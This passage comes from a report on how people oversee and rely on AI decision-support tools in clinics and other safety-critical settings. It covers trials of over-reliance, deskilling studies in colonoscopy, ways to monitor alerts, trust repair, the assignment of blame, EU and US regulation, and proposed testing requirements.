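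Over-reliance was rare mainly because poor advice was rare. Clinicians at least partly followed the advice in 25 of the 42 cases where it was poor, or 60 per cent. If a worse model gave poor advice in 200 of 1,000 alerts and clinicians followed it at the same rate, they would at least partly follow poor advice in about 119 alerts.

Clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They rejected 40 per cent of the poor advice and 22 per cent of the good, but fully followed about a fifth of each. The figures for poor advice are rough because there were only 42 cases, and the 95 per cent interval for its rejection rate runs from about 27 to 56 per cent.

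The panel judged these cases afterwards, and a clinician may have had a good reason that was not in the record. The sample also contains only alerts, so it cannot show what clinicians did when the tool missed an error. A fuller test would include cases where the tool gave a green tick despite a known mistake.

Another measure is how often the system's advice removes a risk. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of primary care in Africa, reports that risk in the clinician's first notes was fully removed in 118 visits, or 8.0 per cent.

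### Physicians who saw the same patients

Notes can improve without the patient's care improving. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with three years of training drafted a plan for each of 660 patients, read feedback from a language model and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated the patient. For most patients, the physician later compared the two plans without knowing which was written after the feedback.

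Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, but the physicians found an error in 64 per cent of the first plans and 63 per cent of the revised ones. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38 to 36 per cent, while the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

The results for laboratory tests were similar. After reading the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, but only one of each would have been positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. The health worker dropped the positive one by mistake, because the model's feedback was to make sure the test was positive before giving treatment.

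Academic physicians who saw only the notes rated the feedback more favourably. They reviewed 59 cases that the researchers had chosen because the first plan looked harmful or the revision had made a large difference, and judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error from 63 to 48 per cent. The physicians who had met those patients judged that the share fell only from 93 to 90 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

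The academic physicians may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better, while the treating physicians may have known that a patient had come in for something else or was unlikely to keep taking the medicine. A hospital should therefore use both kinds of reviewer and look closely at the cases where they disagree.

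### Questionnaires and behaviour

The Nigerian study also shows that people's stated trust can differ greatly from their reliance. At the end, 17 of 19 health workers said they trusted the model's advice, yet they had followed only 34 per cent of its recommendations. Their trust may have been sincere, but it did little to help them choose which recommendations to follow, since they followed 37 per cent of those that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34 per cent of those that would have moved it further away.

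For these percentages, the researchers treated the physician's plan as correct and used GPT-5 to classify the recommendations. Both choices could blur the difference between good and bad advice.

Answers also depend on when and how researchers ask. Health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5 per cent of visits, but 10 of 18 said in the final survey that it sometimes made errors. To report an error during a visit, they had to write an explanation, which may have discouraged them.

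Penda's survey has another common weakness, because clinicians who disliked AI Consult may have been less willing to respond. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians who had the tool responded, and all 36 said it improved their care.

Questionnaires are more useful for explaining behaviour than for measuring it. In Kano, 8 of 18 health workers found the advice too long, which gives a designer something to fix. To measure reliance, testers should compare people's decisions before and after the system intervenes, count partial changes, and include cases where the testers know the system is wrong.

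### Does the pair beat the better partner?

All these studies compared people with and without AI. A harder test is whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 US physicians to write plans for six cases each, based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored each plan on precision, the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and recall, the share of the appropriate actions that it included. Both counted a severe harm 24 times as heavily as a mild one. The final score combined them:

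F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan with 90 per cent precision but 50 per cent recall scores 64 per cent, while one with 80 per cent for both scores 80 per cent. The measure therefore penalises a careful plan that leaves out important steps.

Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Some did not use it, and the rest sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

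The researchers calculated that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians and the model therefore missed different things, which is necessary for a second check to be worthwhile. But no physician worked this way, and the experts who built the scoring system considered only medical harm, so a long plan lost no points for its cost.

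Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The pair tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

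This pattern is to be expected if people cannot tell when the AI is right. Suppose a person is right in 70 per cent of cases and an AI in 90 per cent. If the person follows the AI in a random half of their disagreements, the pair will be right in 80 per cent of cases, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The pair would beat the AI only if the person overruled it mainly when it was wrong.

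The average does not mean that organisations should remove the person. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most gave the AI a well-defined task with all the information it needed, whereas in a clinic somebody still has to examine the patient. The physicians in the sepsis experiment did much better than they would have by always following the AI.

The right comparison depends on the system's authority. If the system only gives alerts, the person and the system together should at least do better than the person alone. If it can block the person's decisions or take over, the organisation also needs to know how well the AI does alone in those cases, and whether the person's overrides improve or worsen the results.

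### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what researchers measured. AI is good at spotting gaps in a record, and in the Kenyan trial clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes. A reviewer who sees only the notes will give higher marks for those additions, even if the patient's treatment barely changes. Complete written plans also raise the NOHARM score. It is much harder to improve laboratory results or reduce treatment failures by writing more.

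The quality of the record also limits the advice. Abaluck and colleagues regenerated the model's feedback using the physician's observations instead of the health worker's. The model's recommendations on tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan further from them.

How clinicians responded to the tool explains another part. In the 2025 study, Penda coached clinicians and compared them with their colleagues, whereas the 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool, which could have made the trial's effect smaller. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement than in a clinic without them.

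The results are therefore less contradictory than they look. AI can improve written plans, clinicians leave much of its good advice unused, and any benefit to patients in ordinary primary care is probably too small for a trial of 10,000 people to detect. The benefit could be larger where serious errors are more common.

### Measuring change over repeated use

People may respond differently to the hundredth alert than to the first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, July 2026) reviewed 274 trials in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 measured whether the algorithm's effect changed with exposure or lasted after the help was withdrawn.

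They recommend estimating four effects at each point in time:

- global effect = always assisted − never assisted
- immediate effect = assisted for the first time − never assisted
- habituation effect = always assisted − assisted for the first time
- skilling effect = assistance just withdrawn − never assisted

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose that after six months, people who have never had the system get 80 per cent of decisions right. Those using it for the first time get 88 per cent, those who have always had it get 84, and those who have just lost it get 77.

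| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 84 − 80 | +4 points |
| Immediate | 88 − 80 | +8 points |
| Habituation | 84 − 88 | −4 points |
| Skilling | 77 − 80 | −3 points |

An ordinary trial would show only the 4-point gain. It would not show that half of the initial benefit had gone or that people had become worse at working alone. People may have begun to ignore correct alerts or to obey wrong ones, and the habituation effect alone does not show which. Measuring reliance separately for right and wrong advice would distinguish the two.

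Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. Some people have the system throughout, some never have it, some start using it at staggered times, and the rest lose it at staggered times. At any point, the researchers can then compare new users, long-term users, former users and people who have never used it.

A common alternative is to switch the system on or off at random for each decision. This is efficient, but it can mislead, because everyone has had some exposure and nobody has had the full amount. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for a case in which people agree with the system more as they get used to it. Over a long trial, the estimated benefit is wrong by

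−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of decisions with help, μ is the system's accuracy, and β is how much full exposure raises the chance of agreement. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the trial underestimates the benefit by 8 percentage points. If people instead grow tired of a generally accurate system's mistakes, the same design makes it look better than it would be in full use.

The double wedge needs many people because it divides them into many groups. In simulations of growing agreement, it needed about 175 people to estimate the average global effect more accurately than the per-decision design when exposure had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. Penda's trial had 103 clinicians. A small organisation may do better to compare people who always have the system with people who never do, and to use a simulator to test the effect of withdrawing it.

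The formal results also assume that the algorithm stays the same, gives a single recommendation and is used by people who do not influence one another. They do not cover language models such as the one behind AI Consult, though the four questions still apply. Air traffic controllers who swap tips with their watch would influence one another, so a trial with them should assign whole watches to each group. If a system rarely intervenes, only a simulator can expose people to enough interventions. People may be more alert in a simulator than at work, so testers should mix interventions into long stretches of routine decisions.

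### Requirements

1. Before launch, at least 50 typical users must work through realistic cases alone and with the system, in random order and without seeing the same case twice. The cases must include at least 200 correct interventions, 200 wrong ones and 200 errors that the system misses. The lower 95 per cent limit on how often users act on correct interventions must exceed the value of a that the organisation used to set its threshold, and the upper limit on how often they obey wrong ones must be below its value of d. If a was 70 per cent and d was 10 per cent, 155 of 200 and 11 of 200 would pass. Users must also make fewer harmful errors with the system than without it, with a 95 per cent interval that excludes no improvement, and finish before the last time to decide. Judges must know the true answer or have examined the case themselves, and the analysis must allow for similar decisions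 by the same user.
2. The organisation must repeat the test after users have had at least three months' exposure, at work or in a simulator. It must compare randomly assigned groups of long-term users, first-time users, people who have just lost the system and people who have never had it, with at least 1,000 decisions in each group. Long-term users must do no more than five percentage points worse than first-time users, and people who have just lost the system no more than five points worse than those who never had it. The 95 per cent interval for each difference must exclude a larger decline, after allowing for similar decisions by the same user. If it does not, the organisation must add people or decisions until the result is clear, and must not extend the system's authority in the meantime.

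## Keeping skill, trust and responsibility in order after deployment

Tests before launch cannot show how people will work with an overseeing system years later. People may learn from its corrections or lose the ability to work without it. The organisation has to find out which is happening and decide who is responsible when a decision goes wrong.

### Lower detection in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

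Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial, in which the date of each colonoscopy determined whether it was switched on. The researchers compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

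| Period | Procedures | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall was still significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. AI appears to add 2.9 points in the later period, but detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than in the earlier period, though that difference was not significant after adjustment. If doctors' unaided skill really fell, trials that compare procedures with and without AI in the same months will exaggerate its benefit.

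But AI use was assigned at random only within the later period, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted by Science Media Centre España, suggested that the extra workload could explain the fall. A different mix of patients could also explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. Detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, which may partly be chance, since unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

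In a letter published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) warned against treating the result as a reason to abandon AI. In reply to this and other letters, the original researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

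| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group showed a significant gain or loss of skill afterwards.

This does not rule out a loss. After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in their detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

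The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady and the doctors who were best at it improved, although doctors might have improved over that time anyway.

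The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk that an organisation should measure, but the usual size of the loss is unknown.

### When feedback teaches

Colonoscopy software marks a growth before the doctor has finished looking, so the doctor can wait for the mark. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had such help. An overseeing system that gives an alert only after a decision leaves the search to the person and then shows them what they missed. This is closer to teaching, which fits the fall in red alerts among AI Consult's users.

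The form of AI help can affect how much people learn. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that offered hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot, and 127 per cent higher with the hints, than without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints largely prevented this loss but did not produce better exam results than ordinary study.

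People are more likely to learn if they commit to an answer first, get a reason they can check, and soon meet a similar case. They are more likely to lose skill if the system answers first, or if they expect it to catch whatever they miss. When the system blocks a decision without explanation, people learn little more than that it refused.

Some skills can be lost without harm. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish over-reliance from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and give more attention to another. A doctor might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. Reallocation becomes unsafe if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. This risk is greater for a grid operator, who has to keep the network running while the software is down, than for a clinic, which can postpone routine colonoscopies.

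### Practice without the system

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice, in routine work or a simulator, and separate audits of performance with and without AI.

When doctors practise without AI on real patients, they can miss polyps they would have found with it. Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, detection was 7.6 percentage points higher with AI. If such doctors performed 1,000 colonoscopies a year and did one in ten without AI, they would find a polyp in about eight fewer patients. The experienced doctors gained no measurable benefit from the AI, so practising without it would do their patients little harm.

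It is also uncertain how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors worked without AI in 47 per cent of their later procedures, but their unaided detection still appeared to fall. If the fall was real, switching the software off some of the time did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

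Evidence from aviation indirectly supports using practice to maintain skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that manual flying performance depended more on recent practice than on length of experience. However, the pilots worked on different fleets, so they differed in more than practice.

Delaying the AI's findings during a colonoscopy may prevent much of the loss of skill. The system could show them only after the doctor had inspected each section of the bowel, while the camera was still close enough to go back. The doctor would search unaided, and the patient would still get a second check. A trial should compare this with ordinary practice while the AI is switched off, because returning to missed areas would lengthen the procedure.

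### What to monitor

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate by person and type of case | A team or a type of alert that needs attention | An expert may override more because they see unusual cases |
| Correct alerts that people ignored | Under-reliance | The record may lack the person's good reason |
| Precision over time | A change in the model, the patients or the equipment | It also falls when people make fewer errors |
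| Near misses | Weaknesses that have not yet harmed anyone | Reports may fall because people fear blame |

Small samples can hide a decline in an alert's precision. Suppose precision is normally 70 per cent and experts check 50 alerts a month. Chance will often move the monthly figure by up to 13 points, so a warning triggered by a 13-point drop would detect a real fall to 60 per cent in only about one month in three. Pooling three months of checks reduces the chance variation to about 7 points and would usually reveal the fall, but the result would come two months later.

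A falling override rate is particularly easy to misread. Suppose people override 66 per cent of 200 alerts at first and 56 per cent later. Any of three changes could produce this fall.

| | Correct alerts followed | False alerts followed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 66% |
| Better alerts | 85 of 170 | 3 of 30 | 56% |
| Better judgement by people | 80 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 56% |
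| Complacency | 60 of 120 | 28 of 80 | 56% |

An independent judgement of which alerts were correct is also needed. If the share of correct alerts has risen from 60 to 85 per cent, the alerts have improved. If that share is unchanged and people follow more of the correct alerts, they have become better at judging alerts. If they follow more of the false ones, they have become complacent.

When people make fewer errors, a larger share of the system's alerts are false, so the override rate may rise. To detect this improvement, experts should also judge people's first decisions, including those that drew no alert.

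### Replacing the model

A new version of an AI system can make fewer errors overall but still introduce new ones, which the organisation has to find. Suppose both versions review the same 1,000 decisions, each with a yes-or-no answer. The old version gets 50 wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. The new version has therefore corrected 30 errors and introduced 10. Experts can find all 10 by judging only the 40 decisions on which the versions disagree.

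The organisation should therefore run the new version silently beside the old one and repeat the launch tests. Before switching versions, it should tell users which kinds of case the new one handles differently, especially any it handles worse. It should also train them on examples of those cases, since a notice that the model has "improved" gives people no reason to change what they do.

A period of reduced authority lets people catch errors that the tests missed. A system that used to block an action could require only an acknowledgement, so that people could go ahead and the organisation could compare the results. Ending the period after 59 correct interventions in a row would put the failure rate below about 5 per cent. At one intervention a week, that takes more than a year, so the organisation may have to add simulated cases.

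Giving a new system less authority is not always safer. An alert cannot save an unconscious pilot, so a new version of a takeover system should run silently while the proven version remains in control. This requires the supplier to keep the old version available during the overlap and let the organisation return to it.

### How trust recovers after a failure

People can lose trust in a machine after one visible mistake, even if it performs better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

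Explaining a system's mistakes can restore people's trust in it, but that trust may not match the system's reliability. In experiments by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), described in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, people looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an unreliable aid. Learning why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when neither was warranted.

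The timing of an attempt to repair trust also matters. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a robot guided people through a virtual building by a poor route before a simulated emergency. An apology or a promise to do better had little effect straight after the mistake, but persuaded more people to follow the robot when given as they were choosing an exit.

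This result is worrying for safety because the apology contained no evidence that the robot had improved. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a physical version of the experiment with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. Too much trust after a failure may therefore be dangerous, as well as too little.

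These experiments were short and used mostly lay people, so they are weak evidence about a hospital team after a serious accident. They do suggest that an organisation should not treat restored trust as proof that a repair worked. It should explain which function failed, which cases the fault affected and what tests the repaired version has passed. Users should then practise in a simulator on cases the fault used to affect and cases the system still handles badly, so that they base their trust on how it performs now. Naming the affected function also helps stop justified distrust from spreading to parts that work, as it did in the F-35B.

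### Who answers for the decision?

When an automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, who may have had little control, protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

After the 2018 Uber crash, for example, the test car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, although prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert while the car did almost all the driving.

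An overseeing system can shift more blame onto the person it oversees, because it leaves a record of its warnings. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked US adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist if they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

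People who expect this may practise defensive obedience, following the system to avoid blame even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a doctor is 70 per cent sure that a warning is mistaken, and that either error would harm the patient equally. The doctor should overrule it. But suppose the doctor expects 10 units of blame for overruling a correct warning and only 2 for obeying a wrong one:

expected blame for overruling: 0.3 × 10 = 3

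expected blame for obeying: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

The doctor is safer obeying the warning unless they are more than 83 per cent sure it is wrong. If an organisation disciplines people every time they override a correct warning, they learn to obey incorrect warnings too.

A fair inquiry should ask what the person could have known and done at the time.

| What happened | When the person should answer | When the organisation or developer should answer |
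|---|---|---|
| The person overruled a correct warning | They had time and clear evidence, and ignored both | Most earlier warnings of that kind were false, or the reason was missing |
| The person obeyed a wrong warning | They knew it was wrong, or skipped a check they had time to make | They had no practical way to check it, or feared punishment for refusing |
| The system wrongly blocked them or took over | They had caused the fault, for instance by knowingly entering false data | In nearly every other case, because the person did not make the final decision |

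More than one party can be responsible. Courts generally judge professionals by whether they took reasonable care, so neither obeying nor overruling a machine is a complete defence. EU product liability rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving negligence. A faulty update can count as a defect.

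### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

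These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first group includes safety components of electricity networks, and the second includes many medical devices. Aviation and rail have their own legislation, and the Act excludes systems used only for defence.

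Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing the model could be such a change, so a hospital should ask its supplier about the legal effects as well as the technical ones.

The amended Act also narrows the definition of "safety component". A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it is meant only for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency. A system that blocks dangerous switching seems to qualify. A provider might describe a similar product as user assistance, so buyers and regulators should compare the description with what the system can do.

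The rules for medical AI may change again, and Article 14 may never apply directly to many of the medical systems it now covers. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission impose specific ones later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The trade body MedTech Europe reports that governments kept devices under both the Act and the device rules in the negotiations over the postponement. But the European Parliament's health committee has since backed a revision of the device rules that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

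### US rules on clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software that advises clinicians as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains which software escapes this regulation. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
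2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. For example, the FDA still oversees a program that predicts whether a patient will have heart problems in the next 24 hours, but it does not intend to enforce its device rules on one that estimates a patient's general risk of future heart problems from ordinary test results.

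The 2026 revision relaxed the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA will not enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, notes that the 2022 version expected more than one option. Cooley also criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 aeronautics article to support its concern about automation bias. Newer evidence supports the concern better, including the trial in which deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' scores.

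Under these conditions, software that automatically blocks a clinician's order would probably count as a device, because it directs the decision. Ordinary drug-interaction alerts can be exempt from regulation, although clinicians override most of them. Hospitals that buy these alerts have to test their precision themselves, because they cannot assume that the FDA has checked it.

### Rules for machines that overrule people

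Article 14 protects people's power to overrule machines. Neither it nor the FDA guidance specifies when a machine may overrule a person, how accurate the machine must be, or how the person can appeal. Article 14 also does not guarantee that the overruled person can override the machine, because someone else, such as a supervisor in a control centre, may be overseeing the system.

The clearest rules cover single functions. EU law requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking that the driver can override. Airline pilots, by contrast, must follow their collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. These rules work because each covers a narrow danger and states who has priority.

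EU data protection law gives people some protection from significant decisions made solely by automated means, including a right to ask for human intervention. This could help a patient or a suspended worker, but the law was not written for a doctor whose order a system has blocked. Until regulators fill this gap, the organisation that grants a system its authority has to write its own rule for such cases and name the person responsible for it.

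### Requirements

1. At least twice a year, experts who cannot see the system's verdicts or users' names must judge at least 200 randomly chosen alerts and 200 decisions that drew none. The share of correct alerts that people follow must be no lower than the value of a used to set the threshold, and the share of false alerts they obey no higher than d. Once a year, users must also make at least 1,000 decisions without the system, in a simulator or under supervision. Compared with the same test before launch, the 95 per cent interval must exclude a fall of more than five percentage points, after allowing for similar decisions by the same user. If any result fails, the organisation must change the alerts, the training or the amount of unaided practice, and repeat the test.
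2. A new version must pass every launch test before it can block an action or take over. After notice and training, at least 59 typical users must each face a simulated case that the new version handles worse than the old one, and every user must reach a sound decision before the last time to decide. Testers must also stage at least 59 incidents across both versions. Using only the log, an independent investigator must establish for every incident which version was running, what it displayed, what the person could see and do, how long they had, and who had approved the system's authority. Passing puts the failure rate in each test below about 5 per cent at the 95 per cent level.
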